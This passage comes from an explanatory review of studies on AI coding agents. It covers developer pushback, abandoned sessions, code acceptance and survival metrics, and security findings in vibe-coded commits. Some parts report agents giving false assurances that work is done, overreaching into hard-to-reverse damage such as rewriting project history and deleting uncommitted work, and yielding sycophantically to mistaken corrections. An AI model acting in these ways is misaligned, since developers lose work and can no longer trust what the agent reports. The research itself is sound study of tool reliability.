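Faulty code ranks only fourth among these breakdowns. The method probably undercounts it, because the chat doesn't show when a developer silently fixes a small error by hand. Better requests would prevent only some of the breakdowns. The team attributed 15% of episodes to vague or incomplete instructions and 36% to agents failing to follow an instruction they had clearly received. It could not find a cause for 27%.

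In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and in 8.44% the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work. The boundary between lost effort and mild damage is approximate, because the model's severity labels matched those of human experts in only 64% of a sample.

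The outcome of 90.67% of the episodes is unknown, though the faults may still have been repaired. When a fix works, developers tend to make their next request without confirming it, and developers who give up may also say nothing, so the logs look the same in both cases.

Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52% and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The share of self-corrections is low largely because of how an episode is defined. If an agent runs the tests, sees an error and repairs it before the developer says anything, that does not count as an episode. Self-correction was more common when the agent had run a malformed command, since the computer reports such an error immediately.

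Tang and colleagues found 0.132 breakdowns per user message in editors and 0.051 on the command line, far fewer than the pushback rate might suggest. One breakdown can draw several complaints, and the second pass applied a strict standard of evidence. Developers can also change their minds without any failure by the agent. They probably object to actual mistakes at a rate somewhere between these figures and the 46% in SWE-chat.

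Breakdowns tend to recur across sessions. The probability of a breakdown was 0.519 when the previous session in the same repository had at least one, and 0.336 when it had none. Some projects may be harder and some developers more demanding, but malformed commands had the strongest tendency to recur, which suggests that nobody had fixed the underlying causes. For example, one agent joined its commands with a symbol that the developer's version of Windows PowerShell did not accept. It switched to separate commands when it saw the error, but an agent starting a new session may not know about the problem. Park and colleagues found that developers on Reddit turned corrections they kept repeating into reusable guidance.

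Breakdowns per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better agents may explain much of the drop, but command-line sessions, which have fewer breakdowns per message, also became more common. Broken instructions and false reports grew as a share of all breakdowns, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank. The share of broken instructions grew both in editors and on the command line, but the increase in false reports was not statistically significant in either setting alone. If the pattern continues, developers will have fewer faults to correct, but a larger share of those faults will come with a mistaken assurance that the work is done.

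### Small steps or the whole task at once

Programmers can make a failed result easier to repair by asking for less at a time. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, compared smaller requests with larger ones in a study of 19 Microsoft developers. The developers worked on 33 open issues (bug reports or feature requests) in projects they had contributed to before. They used Cursor's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from an early generation of coding agents. They resolved 16 issues, or 55% of the 29 that remained after excluding four they dropped for unrelated reasons, such as doubting that the issue was valid.

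Developers who pasted in the whole issue and asked the agent to solve it succeeded on 38% of issues. Those who divided the issue into parts, and moved on only when they were satisfied with the current part, succeeded on 83%. The incremental approach took 11.0 prompts per issue, compared with 7.0 for the whole-issue approach.

The difference is large, but Kumar and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and developers chose their own approach instead of being assigned one. One said that they would hand over a self-contained issue whole but steer the agent through a more complicated one. If others did the same, the one-shot group had easier issues, and the advantage of working in steps is larger than it looks. But the incremental group also read the existing code themselves more often, and their better understanding of it may explain part of their success.

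Small steps may help because they leave the developer less to read and fewer places to look for the fault. When a one-shot attempt failed, the developer had to understand a large, unfamiliar change, often across several files, before they could say what was wrong.

Repair made up much of the work under either approach. Of the prompts that asked for code changes, 52% asked the agent to improve code it had already written. Developers rejected the agent's changes only 10% of the time. In 65% of requests to refine code, developers supplied knowledge of their own that the agent could not have found in the issue or the test output, compared with 49% of requests for new code. It may be hard to know what to tell an agent until it has made a mistake. When developers supplied such knowledge, 14 of 22 issues were resolved, compared with 2 of 7 when they did not.

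Pushback can fail because the agent agrees too readily. One participant found that the agent would undo a change as soon as they called the change wrong, which made them trust the agent less. Such an agent will also follow a mistaken correction. Another participant avoided the problem by asking whether a change might have negative consequences, without giving an opinion. The agent helped solve the issue and found an unnecessary check elsewhere in the code that the participant had not known about.

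The study's setting limits how far these results generalize. Most participants were new to coding agents. The researchers also told them to use the AI for everything except small manual changes, because some people in the pilot had switched to manual editing and never gone back to the AI. Outside the study, more of these repairs would probably have ended with the programmer taking over.

### Long conversations

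In *Sharp Tools*, resolved issues took more prompts on average than unresolved ones (10.3 against 7.1). Records of ordinary chats suggest the opposite. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 378 coding conversations of two or more turns from two large public collections. A language model scored the user's likely satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5, and people reviewed the scores, but nobody asked the users.

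Satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer, and conversations that began badly seldom recovered. Bug fixing made up between 11.5% and 15.1% of the tasks in conversations of two to four turns, 25.5% at five turns and 27.5% at six.

The two findings are compatible if the extra turns serve different purposes. A developer who splits an issue into five parts needs at least five prompts even when all goes well, while someone who sends five prompts about one error is stuck, so conversation length alone can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues classified why users sent each follow-up in the CodeChat topic with the longest conversations, AI tools for business, and looked at every run of three follow-ups. In 16.0% of the runs, the user moved to a different use case three times in a row. Only 1.9% were three consecutive complaints about wrong answers.

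More turns did not reliably improve the code either. Zhong and colleagues ran automatic checkers on the code from stretches of at least five turns about the same program. Between the first turn and the fifth, the share of Java code with missing comments fell from 78.1% to 63.4%, and Python import errors fell from 48.3% to 44.6%. But the share of Python code that used undefined variables rose from 23.5% to 32.8%. In JavaScript, C++ and C#, the most common problems showed no significant change.

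Part of the increase in undefined variables may come from how chat assistants present repairs. A response that shows only the corrected lines will refer to variables defined in an earlier response, and a checker run on those lines alone will flag them. In 11.0% of the 383 repaired syntax errors, the user had asked for the complete program in the message before the repair, so fragments evidently bothered users too. The chat models also could not open the project or run the code, as current agents can.

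### Hard tasks and bad repair

A programmer whose corrections keep failing cannot tell from the failures alone whether the task is beyond the assistant or the conversation has gone wrong on a task the assistant could otherwise do.

Some of the decline in long conversations certainly occurs because hard requests make up more of the later turns, as in Huang's repeated runs. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found this pattern when three older models repaired their own code, with the share of remaining problems that each attempt solved falling exponentially. The paper suggests that stronger models fix more errors at the start and leave fewer solvable problems for later. The kind of task also matters. Zhang and colleagues' scores averaged 3.99 out of 5 for questions about databases and 2.69 for fixing a faulty software configuration.

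Zhang and colleagues also found signs that models respond poorly to correction. The models failed to comply fully with 61.84% of requests to fix bugs and 70.73% of messages that questioned an earlier answer, compared with 45.61% of requests for information. In 46 instances a model stopped following an instruction from an earlier turn, typically within about three turns. But fixing bugs may be harder than answering questions, so these comparisons can't show how much of the failure was due to the conversation.

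An experiment can separate the causes by keeping the task the same and changing only the conversation. Adnan and Kuhn did this with the fresh starts described earlier, keeping the total number of attempts the same. All six models they tested this way solved more problems when the conversation was cleared at a chosen point. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's success rate rose from 84.1% to 92.1%. The problems were no easier after the restart, so the old conversation must have been making these small, older models perform worse.

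A programmer can also open a new session, restate the request and include what the failed attempts revealed. If the new attempt succeeds, the old conversation was probably part of the problem. If it fails in the same way, the task itself is the more likely cause, and there is more reason to split it up or take over. One participant in *Sharp Tools* recommended going back to an earlier point or explaining the task in more detail, because repeatedly asking for fixes could take the work further in the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues had shown all the developers Cursor's button for returning to an earlier point in the conversation, and the developers used it on 15% of their issues.

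## Giving up on the assistant

Some programmers give up on a conversation after several failed repairs and open a new session, still wanting the assistant to do the job. Others throw the code away, finish the task alone or stop using the tool. These decisions are hard to count because logs record what people type and commit, and someone who has given up may do neither.

### What each kind of abandonment leaves behind

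Abandoning an answer leaves the clearest trace, because the agent's log still contains the discarded code. Baumann and colleagues replayed the agents' edits in SWE-chat and compared the result with each commit. Users deleted 29.8% of the lines that agents had written, excluding sessions in which people wrote all the committed code. Some of those lines could have been moved to another file or reworded, so the team checked 100 deletions by hand and found nothing like the deleted code in the commit for 92 of them. A deletion doesn't prove that the answer was bad, since the programmer may have needed a script only long enough to reproduce a bug.

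Abandoned tasks are harder to see. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success scores, and the two most common patterns were work unrelated to the request and an interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. Such an interruption is probably the closest these logs come to recording the moment someone gives up. Takeovers can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary sessions. A quarter of SWE-chat sessions led to commits written entirely by people, mostly, according to the team, because the agent was explaining code, debugging or managing the repository. But a session in which the programmer replaced every line the agent wrote would fall into the same group.

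Providers can't tell from an inactive account alone whether a user has abandoned the tool, gone on holiday or changed employer, but researchers can ask users directly in a survey. Liang, Yang and Myers (2023), in *Understanding the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 410 developers in January 2023, when most assistants only completed code. Of the 306 who reported on GitHub Copilot, 30% said they used it rarely or had tried it and given up. For Tabnine, an older completion tool, the figure was 66% of 118. Both figures include people who still used the tool about once a month, so the share who had quit was smaller. The researchers invited people who followed these tools' projects on GitHub, and only about 4% replied, so the survey can't give a quitting rate for programmers in general.

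### Leaving without a complaint

Suppose a chat assistant writes a date filter that leaves out orders from 31 March, and the programmer closes the window. The log ends with the assistant's confident answer, so it doesn't show whether the programmer noticed the error and left annoyed or copied the code and left satisfied.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often conversations fail without the user complaining. They took 100,000 English conversations, dated April 2023 to May 2024, from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for publishing their chats. Three much newer language models tagged each conversation with signals, such as the user repeating a request or the assistant contradicting itself. Claude Opus 4.6 then read only these signals, decided whether the conversation had failed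 and whether the user had reacted, and assigned any silent failure to one or more of eight patterns.

This method classified 63% of the conversations as failures. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of the failures, reacted in 12%, and caught some problems but missed others in the remaining 9%. The most common pattern was the walkaway, in which the conversation ends with the request unresolved and the user never says anything went wrong.

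Most of the conversations contained a single user message. Users have to send another message to complain about an answer, so a failure in a one-message conversation will almost always count as silent. When Potts and Sudhof kept only conversations with more than one turn, the share of failures that were silent fell from 79% to 50%, but walkaways still made up over 65% of the failures.

The walkaway label is probably too broad to pick out people who gave up. It can apply only where the user left at least one fault unmentioned. If all the failures users reacted to were in multi-turn conversations, as seems likely, such cases made up about 71% of multi-turn failures, and the label covered roughly nine in ten of them. Whether a conversation gets the label also depends heavily on the method. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations themselves, they agreed only 49% of the time on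 whether one was a walkaway. Given the same list of signals, they agreed 91% of the time, which shows that they applied the definition consistently but not that the users had left dissatisfied. In an earlier version of the paper, which assigned the patterns differently, the walkaway was "not especially prevalent".

These figures cover every use of ChatGPT. Potts and Sudhof labeled software development separately and found that visible failures were unusually common there. They suggest this is because code is easy to check and many of the users are experts who notice mistakes and object. The 79% figure is therefore probably too high for programming.

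Users also differ in how readily they object. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had a language model rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in a newer WildChat sample running to July 2025. Among the least fluent users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were silent. Among the most fluent, 64% contained a failure, but only 22.1% of the failures were silent.

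Multiplying the two rates shrinks the contrast. In about 21% of the least fluent users' conversations and 14% of the most fluent users', the assistant failed and the user pointed out no problem. Adding the conversations in which the user caught one problem but missed another brings the figures to 21% and 26%. Fluent users complained much more, but they also attempted harder tasks and left a fault unmentioned at least as often. Part of the link between fluency and complaints comes from the method, because the model rated fluency from the same conversations and treated passive acceptance as a sign of lower fluency.

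### Why users say they stopped

Researchers can ask silent users whether they were satisfied. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets users submit a ChatGPT conversation with a rating and notes on its purpose and how it went. In a two-week trial, 25 students contributed 194 usable conversations. The team counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that they hadn't got what they wanted.

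Across all uses, 23.1% of conversations failed. The rate was 30.0% for conversations with at least one follow-up message and 12.0% for those with none. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns and successful ones 3.12. A few very long conversations raised both averages (the medians were 4 and 2), but the gap remained when the team capped the number of turns.

The follow-ups probably didn't cause the failures. Students who get a good first answer have little reason to write again, so the conversations that continue are disproportionately the ones that started badly. The 12.0% is more surprising. It amounts to about nine conversations, or a fifth of all the failures, in which the student asked one question, didn't get what they needed and left without complaining in the chat.

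Only 25 of the conversations were about coding. Of these, 20 (80%) had follow-ups and eight (32%) failed. In five of the eight failures, repeated prompting never produced a usable result. The sample is too small to compare coding reliably with other uses, and the students chose which conversations to submit, so none of the rates describes their ChatGPT use as a whole.

The students' notes are more useful, because they record what the students did next. One dropped the work after a long coding session, writing that it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped". Another kept getting entirely new commands instead of adjustments to the old ones, and eventually switched to a different programming language. A third found the assistant's data analysis code needlessly complicated and wrote the code by hand. A fourth, who complained that the assistant "talked in circles", did the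 troubleshooting alone and then went back to the assistant with more questions. The first three cases might look much the same in a chat log.

### Why programmers discard code

The developers in the 2023 survey also explained why they gave up on particular pieces of code. Of those who used assistants, 28% said that they often or always abandoned the generated code and wrote their own, while 35% did so rarely or never. Liang and colleagues then asked those who gave up how often each of eight reasons applied:

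| Reason for giving up on generated code | Often or always |
|---|---|
| It doesn't do what I want | 43% |
| It doesn't meet requirements such as security or speed | 34% |
| Its style doesn't match the project | 22% |
| It has too many defects | 21% |
| It uses an interface I know but don't want to use | 17% |
| I don't understand it well enough | 12% |
| It is too complicated | 10% |
| It uses an interface I don't know | 10% |

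Developers mostly rejected code that they understood well enough to see was unsuitable. Only 12% often gave up because they could not understand the code. Rather than discard generated code, 62% said they often edited it to make it usable. A smaller share, 40%, said they often changed the surrounding code or comments and generated a new suggestion.

People who used an assistant less than once a month gave similar reasons for avoiding it: 54% said its code didn't meet their requirements, 48% said it was hard to get the tool to produce what they wanted, and 38% said they spent too much time debugging or modifying its code. A developer who often discards generated code for one of these reasons has some reason to stop using the assistant.

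These answers date from before coding agents spread, and the complaints have changed since. In Tang and colleagues' more recent logs, developers complained more often that the assistant had not followed instructions than that its code was faulty, but the logs seldom show them taking over the work. Reasons for complaining may differ from reasons for giving up, because programmers are more likely to complain while a fix still seems possible.

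### Stopping too late

Some programmers keep using the assistant long after the stopping rule would favour manual work. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) recorded how this happens in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* They gave 25 programmers up to two hours to repair nine short programs in the language Eiffel. They randomly assigned ten programmers to a group that could consult GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, and the other 15 to a group that worked without AI. A verification tool checked each repair by trying to prove mathematically that the program met its written specification, so the programmers found out straight away when a repair had failed.

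The group without AI solved more of the tasks. The researchers avoided detailed statistical analysis because they had so few participants, and the result is weak evidence about current agents. The 50 hours of screen recordings are more informative because they show what people did between prompts.

In what Huang and colleagues call a "hallucination loop", the model proposed a plausible but wrong repair, the verification tool rejected it, and the programmer tried to fix the repair instead of going back to the original bug. This was typical of the two hardest tasks. After several rounds, participants usually still did not understand why the program failed. Some made small changes to the model's code and resubmitted it without clear reasoning, hoping one version would pass.

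Immediate, reliable feedback did not prevent these loops. The verification tool could reject a repair, but its feedback did not show whether the underlying idea was nearly right or hopeless. Trying one more small variation also seems reasonable because each takes little time. But if the idea is wrong, trying more variations helps little because they all fail for the same reason.

Much of the wasted effort went into editing and resubmitting code between prompts, which a chat log would not show. Participants sent only slightly more prompts on tasks they didn't solve (3.6 on average) than on tasks they did (2.8). Prompt counts differed more by experience. Programmers with less than five years' experience sent 25 prompts on average, compared with 4.9 for the others.

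People can also stop too early. On the hardest task, the model gave one participant a list of supposed problems and possible repairs that included the correct one. The participant tried them one at a time, became frustrated and quit before reaching it. The participant had no assurance that any of the suggestions was right, so each failure was a reason to trust the rest of the list less. For someone who knows that exactly one of five suggestions is right, each failure improves the odds for the next, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 4 to 1 in 3. Others gave up on the model altogether, typically after two long, unsuccessful attempts. The risk was highest for those who tried its suggestions one by one and for those who had told it at the start where they thought the bug was.

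Another reason to continue is that the next prompt might solve everything. Quentin Anthony was one of the 16 developers in METR's experiment on coding speed. In a post quoted in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, he called language models "a big dopamine shortcut button" and asked whether people keep pressing a button that has a 1% chance of fixing everything. He found pressing it much more enjoyable than the "grueling alternative".

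If each prompt takes 5 minutes, a 1% chance of success is worth taking only if the manual work would take more than 500 minutes, or over eight hours. But if the programmer counts only the 10 seconds it takes to type "still broken, try again", the threshold appears to be about 17 minutes. Someone who overlooks the time spent waiting and checking could therefore send dozens of prompts, each of which seems worthwhile. Enjoyment complicates the calculation, because a programmer may reasonably prefer 40 pleasant minutes to 30 miserable ones, though an employer who pays for the time might disagree.

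The sunk-cost fallacy is another possible explanation. People commit it when they continue something because they have already spent time or money on it that they can't recover. A programmer who has prompted for 40 minutes may send another prompt so that the 40 minutes won't have been for nothing. This would fit the loops in the recordings, but Huang and colleagues did not test for it. Programmers could also keep prompting because they overestimate the next prompt's chance of success or don't know how to fix the bug by hand.

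Earlier effort can also be a good reason to continue, if it has made the next prompt quicker to write or more likely to work. An experiment could separate this from the sunk cost fallacy by giving two groups of programmers the same half-finished repair and the same notes on what had failed. One group would have spent half an hour producing the repair and notes, while the other would receive them ready-made. With the same information and prospects, both groups should stop at about the same point. If the first group kept prompting for longer, sunk cost would be the likely reason.

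### How missing sessions distort success rates

Because SWE-chat omits sessions in which the programmer threw away everything the agent did, its average success score of 73.2 out of 100 is probably too high. Baumann and colleagues calculated how far it would fall if a share *a* of all sessions were missing for this reason and each deserved a score of zero. The corrected average is 73.2 × (1 − *a*). The same correction applies to the 87.5% of recorded sessions that scored at least 50:

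| Share of all sessions abandoned and unrecorded | Average success score | Sessions scoring at least 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2 | 87.5% |
| 10% | 65.9 | 78.8% |
| 20% | 58.6 | 70.0% |
| 30% | 51.2 | 61.3% |

The dataset can't be used to determine which row is closest to the truth, because it has no record of the missing sessions. Zero may also be too low a score for them, since a programmer can learn something useful from code they discard. If a fifth of all sessions were missing and should have scored 30 on average, the corrected score would be 64.6 instead of 58.6.

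The share of code that users delete changes in the same way. It would rise from 29.8% to about 44% if the unrecorded sessions contained 20% of all the code that agents wrote and users kept none of it.

Missing sessions can even reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose each attempts 100 tasks. The first succeeds on 80, and its users commit something every time, so its recorded success rate is 80%. The second succeeds on 60, but its users discard 30 of the 40 failures without committing anything. Its recorded success rate is therefore 60 out of 70, or 86%, and the worse agent appears better. Trends can mislead in the same way, because the recorded success rate will rise if programmers become quicker to discard bad work. Recording every session from the first prompt, whether or not it leads to a commit, would avoid this error, though researchers would still have to find out why some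 users left without committing anything.

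## Accepting incomplete or flawed code

Researchers can count accepted code because it stays in the project, whereas a programmer who gives up may leave no trace. But the count does not show why a programmer kept the code. For example, if a programmer accepts the agent's date filter that leaves out the orders from 31 March, the count includes that code but not the reason for accepting it.

The programmer may accept the code as a draft and plan to correct the comparison before committing it. Or they may know about the missing day and leave it, because the page's three users can choose 1 April as the end date. A programmer in a hurry may keep the code without checking it. Another may try the filter on March, see a plausible list and not notice that anything is missing.

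Only the draft becomes a working filter. In the other cases the committed code is identical, but the remedies differ. A programmer who didn't check the code needs a reason to check, one who missed the flaw needs a better test, and one who knowingly kept it may not need help.

### What each measure counts

Suppose the agent writes the filter in four edits of 25 lines, 100 lines in all, and the programmer approves every edit. The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions the programmer takes, is 100%. In the last edit, the agent replaced 10 lines of its own earlier code, so 90 of its lines remain when it stops. The programmer then deletes 27 of them, mostly a script for trying out the filter, and rewrites 3 by hand, so the commit contains 60 of the agent's lines.

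Coding efficiency is those 60 lines as a share of all the code the agent wrote, 60 out of 100, or 60%. The code survival rate is the same 60 lines as a share of the agent's code that remained when it finished, 60 out of 90, or 67%. Agents typically overwrite their own code because the user has pushed back, and the survival rate excludes that wasted work. If an agent writes a 10-line function five times and the user keeps only the last version, the survival rate is 100% but coding efficiency is 20%.

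The faulty comparison could be among the 60 committed lines, and none of these figures would change. Finding it takes other evidence, and each kind of evidence picks up only some kinds of acceptance:

| Kind of acceptance | Acceptance rate | Efficiency and survival | Security scanner | Asking the programmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft to edit | Counts as accepted | Later edits and deletions lower the figure | Can't identify it | Can identify it |
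| Flaw kept knowingly | Counts as accepted | Count as kept | May find the flaw, but not whether anyone knew | Can identify it |
| Code kept unchecked | Counts as accepted | Count as kept | Can't identify it | Can identify it if the answer is honest |
| Flaw missed | Counts as accepted | Count as kept | May find the flaw, but not whether anyone knew | Can't identify it |

### Acceptance in early code completion

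Acceptance rate is a suitable measure for code completion, where the programmer either accepts a suggestion or keeps typing. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) found that GitHub Copilot users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reported a similar rate of 22% for 4.5 million single-line suggestions and cited 25% at Google.

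Completion tools offer code without being asked, often before the programmer has finished a thought, and ignoring a suggestion takes little effort. An acceptance rate of 27% therefore does not mean that the other 73% of suggestions were wrong. The rate also depended on the programming language and the time of day, so it could change while the tool stayed the same.

Ziegler and colleagues also checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the file, either unchanged or with less than a third of it altered, after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. They reasoned that a suggestion the programmer accepts and later deletes wastes time both in reading it and in removing it. They then matched the usage records of 2,047 people to a survey about how productive they felt.

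The acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive programmers felt than any measure of how long the code lasted, possibly because programmers found suggestions useful as drafts even if they soon changed them. This would fit the recordings by Mozannar and colleagues, in which programmers later edited about half the suggestions they had accepted before checking them. However, the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance accounted for only about 6% of the variation between users, and feeling productive is not the same as working faster. The researchers who reported this correlation worked at GitHub, the company behind Copilot.

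### How much of an agent's code reaches the commit

In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, the public collection of coding-agent sessions, 59.4% of agent-written code reached a commit, and the survival rate was 65.4%. Users deleted 29.8% of the code and agents overwrote about 8% themselves, which leaves less than 3% that users rewrote by hand.

That last figure looks low compared with what programmers report. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) surveyed 131 software professionals, most of whom had used ChatGPT for coding. Of these, 83% said they used generated code as a reference and modified it, and 36% said they copied and pasted it directly. At least 19% must therefore have reported doing both, which suggests that some people modify the code on some tasks and use it unchanged on others.

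The survey and the logs may differ partly because of the tools programmers used. Someone who copies code out of a chat window has to fit it into the project themselves, while someone using an agent can ask it to make the changes. SWE-chat then records the correction as the agent overwriting its own code, so the programmer appears to have edited nothing.

Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% in the September release. Better agents may have contributed, but so may different users, projects and tools. The September release covers many more projects, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to about 69%. A shift towards vibe coding, in which users keep more of the agent's output, can't explain the whole increase, because coding efficiency was 55.9% even in the other September sessions.

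Baumann and colleagues divided the September sessions by how much of the committed code the agent wrote. It wrote at least 99% of the lines in vibe coding sessions, none in human-only sessions, and an amount in between in collaborative sessions.

| | Vibe coding | Collaborative | Human-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 41.1% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Coding efficiency | 65.0% | 55.9% | – |
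| Code survival rate | 69.9% | 62.6% | – |
| Median computing cost per 100 committed lines | $2.71 | $0.92 | $1.33 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 10.7 min | 5.5 min | 7.6 min |
| Security findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The figures for efficiency, survival, cost and time cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the team could match to particular committed lines.

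### Better code or less scrutiny

Vibe coders kept 9.1 percentage points more of the agent's output than collaborative users did. Of that difference, 5.0 points came from users deleting less, 3.1 from the agent rewriting less, and the remaining 1.0 from users rewriting less by hand.

Fewer deletions could mean that the code was better or that fewer people looked at it closely. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, 20 of them bad, and the user removes 10 of the bad ones. Then 90 lines survive, including 10 bad ones. If only 10 lines had been bad and the user had removed them all, 90 lines would also have survived, all of them good.

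Baumann and colleagues make the same point about their own figures. Users pushed back about as often during vibe coding as in other sessions, so they were not approving everything. But users who don't open the code can only object to flaws they can see on the screen, such as a misplaced button.

The labels are also a poor guide to how carefully programmers checked the code, because they depend on who wrote the committed lines, not on whether anyone read them. A programmer who reads every line but has the agent make each correction counts as vibe coding, while one who fixes 3 of 60 lines by hand and never looks at the other 57 counts as collaborating.

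### What each mode costs

Vibe coding's median computing cost per committed line was nearly three times that of collaborative work, even though users discarded less of the code. It remained more expensive after Baumann and colleagues adjusted for the kind of request and project.

Part of the gap probably comes from how they calculated the cost. They divided the agent's computing bill by all the committed lines, including those the programmer typed. If the agent's work costs $1.50 and the commit contains 60 lines from the agent and 100 from the programmer, the cost is about $0.94 per 100 lines. If only the agent's lines counted, it would be $2.50. Collaborative sessions therefore look cheaper partly because the calculation includes the programmer's lines but not the cost of the programmer's labour.

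The session times have a similar problem. They leave out idle periods of more than two minutes and any coding the programmer did before or after the session. For example, if a programmer writes half the feature by hand after the session, the commit includes those lines, but the session time doesn't include the time spent writing them.

The extra time vibe coding takes may matter more than its extra computing cost. Per 100 committed lines, vibe coding took 5.2 minutes longer than collaborative work and cost $1.79 more in computing. If the programmer watched throughout and earned, say, $60 an hour, the extra time would cost $5.20.

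### Security flaws in the committed code

Baumann and colleagues counted security problems with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it. They scanned each project before and after a commit and counted the findings that were new in the changed files. Vibe-coded commits introduced about one new finding per 2,100 added lines, compared with one per 6,700 for collaborative commits and one per 8,300 for human-only commits.

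Commits also removed old problems. Subtracting those removals leaves a net increase of 0.39 findings per 1,000 lines for vibe coding, 0.07 for collaborative work and 0.08 for human-only work. Compared with human-only work, the net increase was visibly larger only when agents wrote almost the entire commit.

One would expect this pattern if vibe coders kept more code because they checked less, but it is only a correlation from a single scanner. People may choose to vibe code on projects where security matters less or where certain warnings are more common. One rule, which produced 33% of all the findings, flags automated jobs on GitHub that use someone else's component and identify it by a label that the component's owner can later move to different code. The risk is real, but programmers set up these jobs in configuration files, and new projects need more of those files than old ones do.

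The rates also don't show how little of the scanned code came from vibe coding. Across all commits, the rate was 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate, so even allowing for rounding, vibe-coded commits contributed at most about 6% of the added lines and a fifth of the findings. The one rule about borrowed components could therefore account for every finding in vibe-coded commits, though this is unlikely.

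A scanner like this would also miss the error in the date filter. It can detect code that passes a web address straight into a database command, but it has no information about which orders the shop expects to see for March.

### What people say they skip

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blog posts, articles and other informal sources. Of the 132 accounts about checking the code, 36% described skipping tests and review, 29% testing or editing the code by hand, 18% trusting the code without verification, and 10% asking the AI to find its own mistakes.

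These figures are shares of accounts, not people, and one article could supply several accounts. The researchers also excluded articles about experienced developers who supervised the AI without skipping any checks, so skipping checks is probably less common among programmers in general than these figures suggest.

Many of the people in these accounts knew they were taking a risk. Of the 114 accounts about code quality, 68% described the results as fast but flawed. Some people kept code as long as it worked, while recognising that it would be harder to maintain later. They had accepted that there were probably flaws somewhere, which is different from knowing about a particular flaw, such as the missing orders from 31 March, and being able to judge whether it matters.

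In *Good Vibrations?* (2025), Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues looked at why people avoid reading the code. They analysed 134 posts on Reddit and LinkedIn, with more than 5,000 comments, and interviewed 11 people who had tried vibe coding. Many enjoyed flow, a state of absorption in which work seems effortless, and reading long stretches of generated code interrupted it. One person's code had grown from 400 lines to 3,000, and neither they nor the AI could read it any longer. Another worked faster than before but ended the day more exhausted from being "in constant code review mode".

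Some people dealt with this by handing the review back to the AI, for example by asking a reasoning model to look for common vulnerabilities. Pimenova and colleagues note that nobody knows how well this works compared with ordinary code review. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far too confident in their own solutions, which is a reason for caution.

People also checked more when more was at stake. One commenter had about five vibe-coded tools running on their own computer and wrote that "not one of them is remotely shippable". Some commenters advised against vibe coding for safety-critical systems or sensitive data. This is consistent with the rule that checking is worth more when a missed flaw would do more harm. The researchers did not count how many people did this.

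Programmers who do want to check the code may still accept flaws, because there is too much to read or the flaws are hard to spot. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 56% of developers using agents said they inspected the changed lines, and 38% relied on automated tests. But 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

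### Differences by experience

For a later survey, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, recruited 162 people who vibe code, with 54 each in three groups: people without programming training, novice developers and professionals. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median answers were:

| Statement | No training | Novices | Professionals |
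|---|---|---|---|
| I run generated code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| When an error occurs, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups did not differ significantly on the first two statements. People without training were more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging, and more likely than either other group to give up because they could not understand the code. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, including that it often contained flaws. Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap", because people without training are about as aware of the general risk as professionals but less able to do anything about it.

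On a separate question about how often people checked code before using it, about 45% of professionals said "always". The only people who said "never" had no training.

These answers appear to conflict with the earlier review, in which skipping checks was the most common practice. The review's selection of sources partly explains this, and people may also exaggerate their diligence in a survey. The word "check" is ambiguous too. Someone who runs the date filter once and sees a list of March orders can truthfully say they checked it, but some of this behaviour would have counted as skipping checks in the review, whose definition included relying only on whether the code ran.

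The job label may matter less than how much people still program by themselves. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how long and how intensively respondents had used vibe coding, and how many hours they coded without it. Each step up the scale of hours spent coding without it was associated with about 15% higher odds of checking more often. Practice may make people more careful, but careful people may also prefer to write more of their own code. The sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between professionals and people without training.

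### How professionals keep control

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers had chosen, and surveyed another 99. All of them had at least three years of professional experience.

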